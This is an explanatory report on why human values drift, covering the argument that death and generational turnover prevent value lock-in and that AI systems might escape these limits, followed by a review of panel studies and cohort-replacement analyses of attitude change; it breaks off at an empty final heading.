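# Why human values drift: death, generational turnover and the difficulty of knowing what others value

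## What does the argument claim, and what counts as value drift?

Value drift is a lasting change in the values of a person, an institution, a society or an AI system, when the earlier holder of those values did not choose the change or would not have endorsed it. Sociologists and historians have long studied how the values of societies change. More recently, a small group of philosophers and AI researchers took up the subject to learn whether anything people do now can shape the very distant future. Several of them explain in much the same way why no ruler, church or parliament has managed to make its values permanent. People die, they cannot determine the values of those who replace them, and they cannot know other people's values well enough to pick faithful successors. On this account, AI systems might hold one set of values for far longer than any human society has, because their operators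 can copy and inspect them.

### The question behind the argument

The philosopher William MacAskill states the argument most compactly in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. He is answering the objection that the effects of present actions "wash out" over long enough spans of time, with human extinction as the one exception. If so, longtermists, who hold that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, should put preventing extinction well ahead of improving the futures in which humanity survives. MacAskill thinks other events can have effects just as permanent. He estimates that the range of ways the future could turn out, from very good to very bad, will narrow by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or a takeover by AI.

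A natural objection is that civilisation has always been in flux, so why expect the flux to stop? MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but always ends with the ball in one slot. The comparison shows only that flux can end, so he still needs a reason to think that history's flux will end, which the argument about death is meant to provide.

The argument is a few years older than his essay. The physicist Jess Riedel wrote up the case that AI could fix its goals permanently in *Value lock-in notes* (2021). Holden Karnofsky drew on those notes the same year in *Weak point in "most important century"*, where he observed that powerful people can pass their power to children or allies but that "a lot changes in the handoff", and that over long periods there are a lot of handoffs. The fullest treatment is a document that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman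 (2022) posted on the Effective Altruism Forum and that now circulates as Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). They ask what will happen to intelligent life over the next millions or trillions of years, and they consider five answers:

- It goes extinct.
- Darwinian pressure drives it towards maximal reproduction.
- Moral reflection leads it to one "higher" goal.
- Its choices stay unpredictable for ever.
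- Someone could stabilise many features of society for millions of years, in any of many different shapes, so that what happens early on matters enormously.

They defend the last, and only as a claim about what would be feasible. They briefly discuss the separate question of whether anyone would want to do it.

### The premises

MacAskill names three limits on human control: people die, they cannot precisely determine the values of the next generation, and they cannot set up institutions that will reliably represent their goals afterwards. Getting from there to a conclusion about AI takes some further steps. Spelled out, the argument looks like this:

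1. Everyone who holds power or upholds a set of values eventually dies, and someone else takes over.
2. The living cannot precisely determine the values of the people who replace them.
3. The living cannot build institutions that reliably represent their goals after they die.
4. People cannot tell with confidence what a possible successor values, least of all when the successor has a reason to mislead them.
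5. These limits explain a large part of why the values of human societies have kept changing.
6. AI systems could be free of these limits: they need not die, their makers could choose their values, and others could read those values from the systems' internal workings.
7. So AI systems, or institutions that AI systems run, could hold the same values for extremely long periods.

MacAskill does not list premise 4 separately, but it is a large part of why premises 2 and 3 would be true. A founder who could see exactly what each candidate wanted would have much less trouble staffing a faithful institution. Finnveden and colleagues come close to stating the premise when they point out that people today must delegate tasks to other humans, whose goals often differ from their own, whereas developers might one day read an AI system's thoughts directly.

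Premises 1 to 4 describe a lack of control, which does not by itself cause values to change. A mother who cannot determine her daughter's values may still have a daughter who shares them. For mortality to produce drift, something must push the daughter toward different values, or values must be passed on imperfectly from one generation to the next. MacAskill's account allows for such a push. Alongside the limits on control, he lists disruptions: new technology, environmental shocks, leaders' mistakes, rebellion, and interference by other countries.

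The argument therefore depends heavily on premise 5, which is a matter of degree. Its proponents state it cautiously. Karnofsky says that generational turnover "seems like quite a big driver" of change to date. Finnveden and colleagues, writing about succession in dictatorships and generational replacement in democracies, say that the size of the effect is unclear.

### What changes the goals of a living person

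People's values also change during their lives. Finnveden and colleagues list four typical causes: starvation or other biological conditions, ageing, social pressure to adopt certain values, and learning something new or thinking through a new argument. The changes that come with ageing are partly predictable.

Their explanation for all four is evolutionary. Humans pursue goals such as food, status and company, which went along with reproductive success in the environments where humans evolved, rather than trying to maximise their number of descendants. The mix of goals that best served reproduction would have differed between a hungry and a well-fed person, or between a youth and a grandparent, so we would expect people's goals to shift with their circumstances.

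Only some of the causes on this list are related to death. Ageing is, because a medicine that abolished ageing would also postpone most deaths. But someone who lived for a thousand years could still go hungry, give way to neighbours or read a persuasive book, and these causes would have longer to change their values. The list therefore fits awkwardly with the argument that the same people make about mortality. The size of the mismatch depends on how much people's values change within a normal lifetime.

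### Values, drift and lock-in

In this report, values are what a person, group or system wants for its own sake or treats as a standing priority. They differ from factual beliefs and from behaviour, though both are evidence about them.

People use "value drift" in different ways. In *Is value drift net positive, net negative, or neither*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a student writing a thesis on the subject asked which definition to adopt. The student had found some as broad as any change in values and others as narrow as a loss of motivation to do altruistic things. The LessWrong entry *Value drift* covers both people and AI systems, and describes changes that often happen in ways nobody originally intended. The definition at the head of this section keeps that element and adds that the change must last. Under this definition, a starving man's willingness to rob his friend is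 not value drift if the idea horrifies him after a week of meals.

Drift in this sense need not be bad. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Value drift* acknowledges that people may grow wiser over time. MacAskill discusses Max Planck's suggestion that science advances as older scientists die, and wonders whether moral progress works the same way. If it does, much of what people now call progress was drift away from the values of people who have since died.

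Finnveden and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They assume roughly human ability and do not rely on anything far beyond it.

Lock-in is harder to define. Finnveden and colleagues say that a feature of the long-term future becomes locked in at a given time if it was notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards. They apply this to values by describing global value lock-in as an event before which powerful actors might end up with any of many different values, and after which they all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely ever to adopt values outside it. The survey *What is lock-in* also records a simpler definition that Finnveden gave in an interview, in which a property is locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time.

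An event can count as lock-in under one of these definitions but not the other. MacAskill imagines that either the United States or China becomes the dominant world power after the arrival of AI far more capable than humans. The government of that power might change beyond recognition over the centuries. But its rise to dominance would still have narrowed what the future could contain, which is enough for lock-in on the fuller definition.

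Under an older definition from the philosopher Toby Ord, something is locked in when it is almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues avoid this definition because it depends on who is supposed to be able to change things. If rulers could alter their society but never will because they do not want to, it is locked in for all practical purposes. Finnveden and colleagues admit that their own definition does not distinguish a rash decision to freeze today's opinions from the settled view of a society that has thought hard and remains willing to reconsider.

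### Turnover without drift

A population's average values can stay the same even when most of its members are replaced and many of the rest change their minds. Value churn is the gross change in who holds which values. It needs a separate name because someone making the argument about death can easily go from "the people changed" to "the values changed".

A hypothetical town has 1,000 adults. Half put religious tradition first and the other half put personal freedom first. Over thirty years, 400 of them die, 200 from each group, and 400 young adults replace them. The 600 survivors were evenly divided at the start. Here are three ways the thirty years might go.

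| | Survivors who give up tradition | Survivors who take it up | Newcomers who favour tradition | Town's share for tradition at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Churn only | 90 | 90 | 200 of 400 | 50% |
| Cohort replacement | 90 | 90 | 120 of 400 | 42% |
| Within-person change | 90 | 10 | 200 of 400 | 42% |

In the churn-only case 400 people have gone and another 180 have switched sides, so 580 of the original 1,000 are either dead or converted. The town as a whole has not moved at all. (An individual family may well have. A traditional father whose daughter chose freedom has seen drift in his own line, even though a stranger's son went the other way.)

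The other two cases end with the same fall of eight points. A cohort is the people born in the same span of years. Under cohort replacement, the average changes because older cohorts die and younger ones with different values enter. Under within-person change, the people who stay in the population change their own values, and the newcomers are split exactly as the dead were. A pollster who recorded only the town's average at the start and the end could not tell these two cases apart. The argument about death depends on much of the value change in real history having come from cohort replacement.

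Cohorts are also less distinct than the table suggests. The sociologist David Riesman remarked in *Found Generation* that people are not produced in batches, so the boundaries between generations are partly the analyst's choice. Riesman thought that a real gap between young and old opens only in certain countries and periods. Elsewhere one generation follows another smoothly, and some young people always resemble their ancestors more than their peers.

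### One change, four readings

Even when a population's attitudes have clearly changed, it can be unclear whether its values have. Suppose that in 1830 most people in a mill town see nothing wrong with ten-year-olds working at the looms, and that in 1930 most of their descendants find this appalling.

This could be drift. Perhaps people in 1830 valued usefulness and obedience in a child, while their descendants value a sheltered childhood for its own sake, which the earlier generation would have called soft.

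The change could be reflective, meaning that people who held the earlier values would have accepted it after thinking it through by their own standards. The town already believed that the strong should not exploit the helpless, and eventually somebody made clear that this covered children in the mill.

What looks like value drift could be a change in behaviour because circumstances changed. Parents in 1830 would have preferred to keep their children at home or in school, but they needed the wages, and told themselves and others that the work did no harm. By 1930 families had more money.

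Or people may have acquired new factual beliefs. Both generations wanted healthy children who would do well in life, but the later one had learned that mill work damages the lungs and that schooling pays.

These readings lead to different predictions. The circumstances reading implies that children would go back to work if poverty returned, without any change in values. The factual reading implies that objections would fade if the medical evidence turned out to be wrong. If values had drifted, the objections would remain in both cases. Drift is harder to separate from reflective change, because the distinction depends on what the people of 1830 would have said.

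Finnveden and colleagues face the same problem with AI systems that keep learning, and they suggest three signs of drift. The first is that the later views plainly contradict values the earlier version had stated clearly. The second is that the earlier version, on hearing an honest summary of the later views, would be confident that its successor had broken a rule it never wanted broken. The third is that the later views depend on something their holders consider irrelevant, such as the order in which they heard the arguments.

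All three apply to people in principle. If the great-granddaughter objects to child labour only because of which pamphlet she read first, that looks like drift, even if her great-grandfather might have come to agree with her. But nobody can give him the summary and ask whether he agrees. The evidence for dead people is always indirect, and much of what looks like drift in the historical record may fit one of the other readings.

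### Two rival answers

One rival answer is that people do die and leave imperfect heirs, but other forces cause most changes in values. According to an essay at the History News Network, some nineteenth-century writers on generations believed that new generations cause social change by bringing new ways of thinking. Others believed that generations differ because each was shaped by the events it lived through, in which case the events cause the change and the generations mostly carry their effects forward. Shulman himself, in an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, attributes much cultural change to technologies such as the printing press and to rising incomes, and adds that fashion keeps some things changing regardless. If this answer is right, premise 5 is false or much weaker than it sounds, and an AI system's freedom from death would remove only a minor source of drift.

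On the other rival answer, death may have mattered a great deal for humans, but removing it would not be enough to stop values drifting, because agents that do not die drift too. The economist Robin Hanson (2022) raises this objection in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, and his examples include firms, nations and software.

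## How much do a person's values change during life?

The argument about death is strongest if adults keep the values they had at twenty, because a society's values can then change only as people join or leave it. If adults often change their values, death explains much less. If they seldom do, that is also some evidence that agents that never die would keep theirs.

To measure how much a person's values change, researchers run panel studies, in which they ask the same people the same questions several times over a period of years. Comparing young and old people on a single date isn't enough. *Human Values Across the Lifespan* compared people aged 18 to 75 and found that older people gave more weight to conservation values such as security and tradition, and less to openness to change. Their values may have changed with age, or they may have held these values since a stricter childhood.

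### Rank order and mean level

A group's values can be stable in two senses. Rank-order stability is high when the people who scored highest on a value still score highest later. Mean-level stability is high when the group's average stays put. Suppose four friends rate the importance of tradition from 1 to 6 when they are 20, and again when they are 40:

| | At 20 | At 40, case A | At 40, case B |
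|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Bilal | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Carla | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Dmitri | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| Average | 3.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Rank-order correlation with age 20 | | 1 | −1 |

In case A all four people have become more traditional, but their order is the same. A researcher who looked only at the correlation would conclude that nothing had changed, although the whole group has shifted without anyone dying. In case B the four have only swapped places, completely reversing their order.

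### Error that looks like change

People also give different answers when nothing about them has changed. Carla may rate tradition 4 on most days, 5 after a family wedding and 3 when she is hurrying through the form. Errors like these pull the correlation between two waves of a panel below 1. If they are random and equally large in both waves, then

observed correlation = true correlation × reliability,

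where reliability is the share of the variation in people's scores that reflects real differences between them. With a reliability of 0.8 and no real change at all, the observed correlation would be 0.8, which a reader could easily mistake for a modest amount of change.

A third survey wave helps separate real change from measurement error. If people's answers vary only through error, their wave 1 answers should correlate as strongly with wave 3 as with wave 2. If their values are changing, the correlation should fall as the gap between waves grows. With a reliability of 0.8 and a true correlation of 0.9 between consecutive waves, it would fall from 0.72 between waves 1 and 2 to about 0.65 between waves 1 and 3.

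### Panels that ask about values directly

Many psychologists measure values with questionnaires based on the work of Shalom Schwartz, who arranged ten basic values, such as power, security and self-direction, in a circle. Values close together on the circle are compatible, and those on opposite sides conflict. Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues, in *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, gave one of these questionnaires to 270 people aged 20 to 28 on three occasions, four years apart. Averaged over the ten values, the rank-order correlation was 0.69 between the first two occasions and 0.77 between the second and third. If the scales had a reliability of 0.8, the true correlations would be about 0.86 and 0.96.

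On average, conservation, power and self-transcendence (concern for other people and for nature) also became more important to the group, achievement became less important, and openness to change stayed level. Vecchione and colleagues compared how each person ranked the ten values from one occasion to the next. For three-quarters of the respondents, the rankings correlated above 0.45 over the first four years and above 0.61 over the next four. The remaining quarter had either changed their priorities considerably or filled in the form carelessly.

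Other researchers have found much lower correlations over shorter periods. In *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, Bardi and colleagues surveyed Australian adults twice, two years apart, and found correlations ranging from 0.26 for power to 0.58 for self-direction. Measurement error seems a likelier explanation for much of the gap than real change, because it would be odd for Australian adults to change more in two years than people in their twenties did in four. But two surveys are too few to tell.

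Error can't explain all of the change, though. *The structure of intraindividual value change* reports four longitudinal studies in which people who came to care more about one value also tended to care slightly more about compatible values and less about conflicting ones. Random errors would not produce this pattern, but a passing mood might. Someone who has just been burgled may rate security higher and adventure lower, then return to their earlier ratings within the year.

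In *Intra-Individual Value Change in Adulthood*, Schuster, Pinkowski and Fischer (2019) reviewed the longitudinal research that used Schwartz's values and found 19 publications covering 25 samples of adults. Later researchers cite their review as evidence that adults' values rarely change, and also that they can. Both claims can be true, but the argument about death depends on how much lasting change there is.

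### Settled dispositions and active updating

*Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (2020), by the sociologists Kiley and Vaisey, presents a test for lasting change based on two simple models of how a person comes to answer a survey question.

Under the settled dispositions model, each person enters the study with a fixed tendency to answer in a certain way. On any given day the week's news or a misread question may push the answer up or down, but the push has no effect on later answers:

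answer now = fixed tendency + temporary influence

Under the active updating model, people start from what they said last time and add whatever has influenced them since. Each push becomes part of the new baseline:

answer now = previous answer + new influence

Suppose a man agrees in 2008 that a working mother can have as warm a relationship with her children as a mother who stays at home, and disagrees in 2010. If he is an active updater, the best guess for his 2012 answer is his 2010 answer, and his 2008 answer adds no information. If his disposition is settled, the two earlier answers are equally informative, and the best guess is their average.

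Kiley and Vaisey put both possibilities into one equation for the expected answer in the third wave:

expected *y*₃ = *α* + *β* [*φy*₂ + (1 − *φ*)*y*₁]

Here *y*₁, *y*₂ and *y*₃ are a person's answers in the three waves, and *α* is a constant. The number *φ* is the weight on the more recent of the two earlier answers. It should be 0.5 if everyone's disposition is settled, and move towards 1 as lasting change becomes more common. The number *β* measures consistency, and is 0 if people answer at random and close to 1 if their earlier answers predict the third well.

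They applied this to 183 items from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults that interviewed three separate samples between 2006 and 2014, each three times over four years. For 75 of the items, about 40 percent, a model with *φ* fixed at 0.5 was preferable, so these items showed no sign of lasting change. The other 108 showed some lasting change, but usually not much. Most values of *φ* were between 0.5 and 0.6.

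One of Kiley and Vaisey's examples shows how little lasting change there can be. Of the 2,259 people who said in all three waves whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after rape, 257 changed their answer between the first wave and the second. If all the changes were temporary, about half of the 257, or 129 people, would give the new answer again in the third wave by chance. In fact 147 did. They treat the extra 18 people, less than 1 percent of the sample, as the evidence of lasting change.

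This seems slightly too low. If 37 people had really changed their minds and half of the other 220 repeated the new answer by chance, the total would also be 147. But 37 people is still less than 2 percent of the sample, on an item with a higher *φ* than three-quarters of the others. By Kiley and Vaisey's own method, fewer than 1 percent of people made a lasting change on most items, and no more than 5 percent did on any item.

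Their test cannot detect a shift of the whole population in the same direction, as in case A above, because the constant *α* absorbs the shift and *φ* does not reflect it. Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, partly dealt with this by fitting models to the averages and variances in all three waves as well as to the final answers. They analysed the three samples separately, giving 536 combinations of item and sample. A settled dispositions model fitted best in 71 percent of these and an active updating model in 16 percent, with the rest inconclusive. A very strict model, in which nobody updates and the average never moves, fitted acceptably in 83 percent of cases, so large shifts of the whole population were also uncommon over the four years.

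The survey items on which people's answers did change are often poor examples of values. Only three items favoured active updating in every sample: reading a newspaper, having a gun at home and going to a bar. The highest *φ* in the 2020 analysis was for confidence in the leaders of the executive branch. That result came almost entirely from the sample in which Barack Obama replaced George W. Bush between the first and second waves, so a respondent's confidence could have changed even if they wanted the same things from a president throughout.

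Some exceptions are closer to values. All six items on gay rights showed lasting change, while party leaders were publicly changing their positions. An item on whether children should obey adults or think for themselves also showed lasting change, though that issue did not have the same public prominence.

### Does change stop after thirty?

A long-standing explanation for why adults' outlooks are stable is that people form their outlook when young and then keep it. Krosnick and Alwin, in *Aging and Susceptibility to Attitude Change*, used American election panels from 1956 to 1980 to test two versions of this explanation. The impressionable years hypothesis is that people are very open to change in late adolescence and early adulthood, and that their openness then drops steeply and stays low. The increasing persistence hypothesis is that people gradually become more resistant to change throughout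 their lives.

When Kiley and Vaisey looked only at respondents over 30, the evidence of lasting change disappeared on whether most people can be trusted and on whether respondents considered themselves liberal or conservative. On how much the government should spend on health care, older people still changed their views, though less than younger people did. But only 22 of the 108 items with some lasting change showed a consistent difference by age, and older people changed more on eight of those. One of the eight was whether ageing parents should live with their children, which many people have no reason to think hard about in their early twenties.

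Studies of values also suggest that much of the change comes early. In *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence*, Vecchione, Spagnolo and colleagues followed 465 high-school students from age 15 to 18 and found that, on average, both power over others and care for nature became more important to them. *Normative value change across the human life cycle* compared five cohorts in 26 European countries and found that people in most cohorts put concern for others further ahead of self-advancement as they entered adulthood.

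*Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) followed 1,599 Dutch people, aged 16 to 84 at the start, for twelve years. Change was concentrated among Millennials, the youngest generation in the sample. That fits the impressionable years hypothesis, but Millennials might also be an unusually changeable generation. Separating the two explanations would require another panel, with a different generation in its twenties. Some values also changed among older adults, who came to care more about security and self-direction and less about power and stimulation.

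### Small changes over longer periods

Four years is a short time to detect change in an adult. Lersch (2023), in *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course*, used 428 measures of attitudes and values from six panel surveys in five countries, some of which had run for decades. His model gives each person their own starting point and slope, so that someone can become a little more religious or a little less trusting every year, with answers also fluctuating around that line. Lersch concluded that people do change in lasting ways during life, but that these changes are small compared with the differences between people.

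Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues think the two camps disagree less than they appear to (*Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*). Lersch's model did best on 297 of his 428 measures, settled dispositions did best on 112, and active updating in Kiley and Vaisey's sense did best on none. But Lersch found an average change of only about 0.07 standard deviations per decade (a standard deviation is a common measure of how widely people in a population differ).

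They therefore asked how much people change, not just whether they do. For each of 609 items from seven panels, they divided the variation in people's answers into stable differences between people, steady change within people, and fluctuation that follows no trend. Steady change accounted for a median of 9 percent of the variation that remained after they excluded fluctuation, and at most 26 percent for any item. The share was particularly low for religious identity, gender roles and civil liberties. On more than 80 percent of the American items, steady change made up a smaller share among college graduates than among non-graduates.

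The 9 percent understates how much people's values can change in adulthood. If a woman lost her faith at 40 and joined the panel at 60, her unbelief counts as a stable difference between her and her churchgoing neighbour. Edelmann and colleagues also found that the share due to change usually rose when they followed the same item for longer.

Small changes also add up. If a different 1 percent of people make a lasting change on some question every two years, a quarter will have changed over fifty years of adult life. At 2 percent, half will have. Some of these changes would cancel each other out, so we can't tell from the low rates how much of a society's value change comes from living people changing their minds. But the rates make it unlikely that many adults overhaul their values every few years.

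### Beyond a normal lifespan

Most of this evidence is about attitudes to questions such as abortion or public spending, so it bears on values only indirectly. A person can change their view of a spending programme without changing their values, for example by learning that it doesn't work. Fewer panel studies have measured values directly, and most of those were short. According to *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, most had intervals of between three months and three years, and the participants were mainly whoever was easiest to recruit. Many questions also offer only two or three options, so a person can shift somewhat and still give the same answer.

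Very old people are also scarce in the data. Edelmann and colleagues excluded anyone over 79, although some psychologists think that people become more open to change again late in life. Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026) note in *Personality traits are less stable than people think* that decades of research have refuted the old view that adults' traits are "set like plaster". Traits such as extraversion are not values, but the refutation of that view is a reason to be cautious about assuming that adults' values are settled.

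The stability of people's values between 30 and 70 may be a poor guide to how much they would change over 200 years. If Lersch is right that people adapt as they move through life, they may change so little in middle age partly because their jobs, marriages and friends stay much the same. Someone who lived for 200 years would probably go through several careers and marriages, and see many more public upheavals like the one over gay rights. Even at 0.07 standard deviations per decade, a person who kept drifting in one direction would move 1.4 standard deviations in two centuries, enough to go from the middle of the original population to beyond nine-tenths of it. They might equally drift back and forth and end up close to where they started.

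## How much of a society's value change comes from generations replacing each other?

Most panel studies find that adults seldom make lasting changes to their views. Yet within about thirty years, Americans went from mostly condemning same-sex relationships to mostly accepting them. Cohort replacement could explain how both are true. Sociologists estimate its contribution by dividing the change in a population's views into the part due to replacement and the part due to individuals changing their minds.

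### Dividing up a change

Suppose that over 20 years, 30 percent of a country's adults die and the same number of young adults take their place. Thirty percent of those who die supported some norm, compared with 70 percent of the newcomers. Among adults who live through the whole period, support rises from 50 to 55 percent.

At the start, total support is 0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 50 = 44 percent. At the end it is 0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 55 = 59.5 percent. To see where the 15.5 points come from, write *r* for the share of adults replaced, *L* and *E* for support among the leavers and the entrants, and *S*₀ and *S*₁ for support among the stayers at the start and the end. Then

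total change = [*rE* + (1 − *r*)*S*₁] − [*rL* + (1 − *r*)*S*₀] = *r*(*E* − *L*) + (1 − *r*)(*S*₁ − *S*₀)

The first term, 0.3 × 40 = 12 points, is the contribution of replacement. The second, 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 points, is within-person change. So replacement accounts for 77 percent of the 15.5-point rise.

Another reasonable way to divide the change is to ask what would have happened if nobody had died or come of age. If the people who died had lived on and shifted by 5 points like everyone else, support would have risen from 44 to 49 percent. By this method, within-person change contributed 5 points and replacement contributed 10.5, or 68 percent of the total.

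Both versions leave out migration. Emigrants leave a population without dying, and immigrants enter it at any age, often with values they formed in another country, but the formula would count both as replacement. Population growth also affects the result. If 300 people out of 1,000 died and 450 newcomers arrived, final support would be 60.9 percent instead of 59.5, even though every group held the same views as before.

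### Surveys that question new people each time

To apply the formula directly, a researcher would need to know who had died and how the survivors' views had changed. But most long-running surveys draw a new sample each time. The sociologist Glenn Firebaugh published a way around this in 1989, which Kranjac and Wagmiller (2021), in *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships*, explain and apply. The researcher pools all the surveys and fits one equation:

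support = *a* + *b* × survey year + *c* × birth year

Here *b* is how much the average member of a cohort changes per calendar year, and *c* is how much people born in one year differ from those born the year before. The two contributions are then

within-cohort change = *b* × years between the first and last survey

replacement = *c* × rise in respondents' average birth year

If each cohort's average changes by 0.2 points a year (*b*), each later birth year adds 0.4 points (*c*), and the population's average birth year rises by 18 years over two decades, then within-cohort change contributes 4 points and replacement contributes 7.2.

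A cohort's average can move without any of its members changing their minds, if people with one view die sooner than people with the other, so within-cohort change is not quite the same as within-person change. The political scientists Abramson and Inglehart (1992), in *Generational Replacement and Value Change in Eight West European Societies*, stopped using the scores of very old cohorts for this reason. The values they were tracking were more common among richer and better-educated people, who also lived longer.

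The result also depends on the length of the period, as Kranjac and Wagmiller acknowledge. Over a century almost every adult is replaced, so *r* is close to 1 and the within-person term almost disappears, whatever caused the change. If a man turns against slavery at 40 and brings up his children to oppose it, he counts towards within-person change in a 20-year study. By the end of a 100-year study he is dead, and his descendants count towards replacement. The claim that replacement produced most value change over the centuries is therefore trivially true, and we can learn little from it about whether anyone had to die for the change to happen.

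### Age, period and cohort

A difference in values between old and young people can have three sources. Age effects come from growing older. Period effects come from events that influence everyone at the time, such as a war. Cohort effects are the lasting influence of growing up in particular years. These effects are hard to separate because a person's age is the survey year minus their birth year, so any two of these numbers determine the third.

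Suppose that every cohort's support for a norm stays level from one survey to the next, and that people born in each year are half a point more supportive than those born the year before. Two explanations would fit these figures equally well. The more natural one is that people form their view when young and keep it. The other is that people lose half a point of support with every year of age while the changing times add half a point a year to everyone, so each cohort stays level and the young are more supportive only because they are young. If the times then stopped changing, average support would keep rising for decades under the first explanation, but would stop rising under the second as long as the mix of ages stayed the same.

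More data wouldn't help. Write *A*, *P* and *C* for age, period and cohort, and *α*, *π* and *γ* for their effects per year. Since *A* = *P* − *C*,

*αA* + *πP* + *γC* = (*α* + *π*)*P* + (*γ* − *α*)*C*

A regression can recover only the two bracketed quantities, so in Firebaugh's method the within-cohort term mixes period and age effects, and the replacement term mixes cohort and age effects. Following the same people over time doesn't separate these effects, because people get a year older every calendar year.

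To separate the three effects, researchers have to assume something they can't confirm from the data, such as that ageing has no effect of its own. *Public Support for Democracy in the United States Has Declined Generationally* reports that support for democracy, adjusted for age, has fallen with each successive cohort of Americans born after the 1940s. If the adjustment is wrong, some of that decline may disappear as young Americans get older.

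Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey (2024), in *Opinions on hard-to-discuss topics change more via cohort replacement*, think a study of replacement doesn't need the full separation, because it only needs to establish whether cohorts' views stay level. That is true for calculating replacement's share of the change. But in the example above, the cohorts' views stay level on both readings, and replacement drives the change only on the first.

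### A change among the living

The clearest case of living people changing their minds is American opinion on homosexuality. Kranjac and Wagmiller used answers from 39,772 respondents to the General Social Survey. The share who said that sexual relations between two adults of the same sex were "not wrong at all" rose from 11.8 percent in 1973 to 58.3 percent in 2018. They divided the rise as follows, in percentage points:

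| Period | Replacement | Within-cohort change |
|---|---|---|
| 1973–1991 | +4.8 | −4.6 |
| 1991–2002 | +4.9 | +9.6 |
| 2002–2018 | +8.2 | +21.0 |
| Whole period | +17.4 | +27.2 |

(The two columns don't add up exactly to the observed change, because the method fits straight lines to a trend that was not straight.)

Over the whole period, within-cohort change accounted for 58 percent of the rise in acceptance and replacement for 37 percent. In the first period, opinion barely moved because newcomers were becoming more accepting while existing cohorts became less so. Afterwards, replacement and within-cohort change both increased acceptance. Kranjac and Wagmiller note that Dawn Baunach and others had also found that within-cohort change contributed more than replacement.

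When Kranjac and Wagmiller controlled for characteristics such as education, religious attendance and political views, the replacement effect, already the smaller part of the change, fell by 46 percent. Much of the effect is therefore associated with differences in the characteristics of newer cohorts, and not only with when people grew up.

Support for same-sex marriage rose even faster, from 11.6 percent of Americans in 1988 to 59.2 percent in 2016, according to Rosenfeld's *Moving a Mountain*. That is too fast for replacement alone to explain. At the rate of turnover in the worked case, 42 percent of adults would be replaced in 28 years. Even if everyone who died had opposed same-sex marriage and every newcomer had supported it, support would have risen by only 42 points, but it rose by nearly 48.

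The younger generation was also far from unanimous. *Same Sex, Different Attitudes*, from The Society Pages, reports Pew Research Center polls in which support for same-sex marriage rose from 51 percent in 2003 to 70 percent in 2013 among Americans born after 1980, and from 17 to 31 percent among those born between 1928 and 1945. *Increased Support for Same-sex Marriage in the US* (2020), an analysis of 13,483 adults, likewise attributes the increase mainly to period effects. When Pew asked people why they had changed their minds, about a third said they knew someone who was gay.

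### Postmaterialist values in Western Europe

Ronald Inglehart made the best-known argument for the importance of generational replacement. He held that people's basic values largely reflect the conditions they grew up in, and wrote in *Changing Values among Western Publics 1970–2006* that these values "change mainly through intergenerational population replacement".

His surveys asked Europeans to pick their country's two most important goals from a list of four: maintaining order, giving people more say in government decisions, fighting rising prices, and protecting freedom of speech. He classed people who picked order and prices as materialists, those who picked more say and free speech as postmaterialists, and everyone else as mixed. A country's score is the percentage of postmaterialists minus the percentage of materialists.

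Abramson and Inglehart measured the contribution of replacement by comparing the real population with an imaginary one in which nobody dies or comes of age, as in the second way of dividing up the worked case. In the imaginary population, they kept each cohort at its original share and let its score change as the surveys recorded. If the real population became more postmaterialist than the imaginary one, the difference was due to replacement. They concluded that replacement was the main force behind the growth of postmaterialism in France, Italy and Ireland between the early 1970s and 1990, and that it contributed to the growth in West Germany, Britain, the Netherlands and Denmark. In Belgium it may have prevented a move towards materialism.

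*Postmaterialist Values and Adult Political Learning* (Tormos 2012) repeated the calculation for six of these countries and extended it to 1999. Up to 1984, the real population became more postmaterialist while the imaginary one showed no trend, as Abramson and Inglehart had found. Over the full period, the imaginary population became more postmaterialist too. Tormos attributes between 63 and 76 percent of the increase to change within cohorts.

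The higher figure is an overestimate. It comes from a version in which Tormos drops a cohort from the imaginary population once its members make up less than 10 percent of the real one. He had good reasons, since small samples are unreliable and a cohort's longest-lived members are not typical. But the oldest cohorts were also the most materialist, so dropping them raises the average even if nobody's values have changed. This brings back part of the effect of death, which the imaginary population was supposed to exclude.

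The 63 percent figure comes from a version that keeps every cohort, but it depends on fitting a straight line to scores that fell, rose and partly fell again. The line for the real population rises by 26.8 points, whereas the actual score rose by only 15.3, from −27.6 in 1970 to −12.3 in 1999. If we use only the cohort scores that Tormos reports for those two years and weight them by the cohorts' shares in 1970, the imaginary population rises by about 4 points, which would make within-cohort change only about a quarter of the total.

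I wouldn't put much weight on that figure either, because single years are noisy. People born between 1946 and 1954 scored 4 in 1970, −27 in 1981, 3 in 1989 and −12 in 1999, so the answer depends heavily on the start and end years. Cohorts did move up and down together in these data, and the oldest generally remained more materialist than the youngest.

Some of this movement probably wasn't value change. One of the four goals is fighting rising prices, and people pick it more often when prices are rising fast. In seven of the eight countries that Abramson and Inglehart studied, the correlation between inflation and materialism was above 0.6. A woman who picked that goal in 1981 and free speech in 1989 may have wanted the same things in both years but worried less about grocery prices in 1989.

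Accounting for inflation doesn't make forecasts based on replacement reliable, though. Abramson and Inglehart's earlier projection of the growth of postmaterialism was too low, because all six cohorts they could track from 1985 to 1990 moved towards postmaterialism. They said they could estimate future replacement but not future period effects. Tormos argues more generally in *The Rhythm of Modernization* that people adapt their beliefs throughout life, so societies modernise faster than theories of replacement predict.

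### Results across many attitudes

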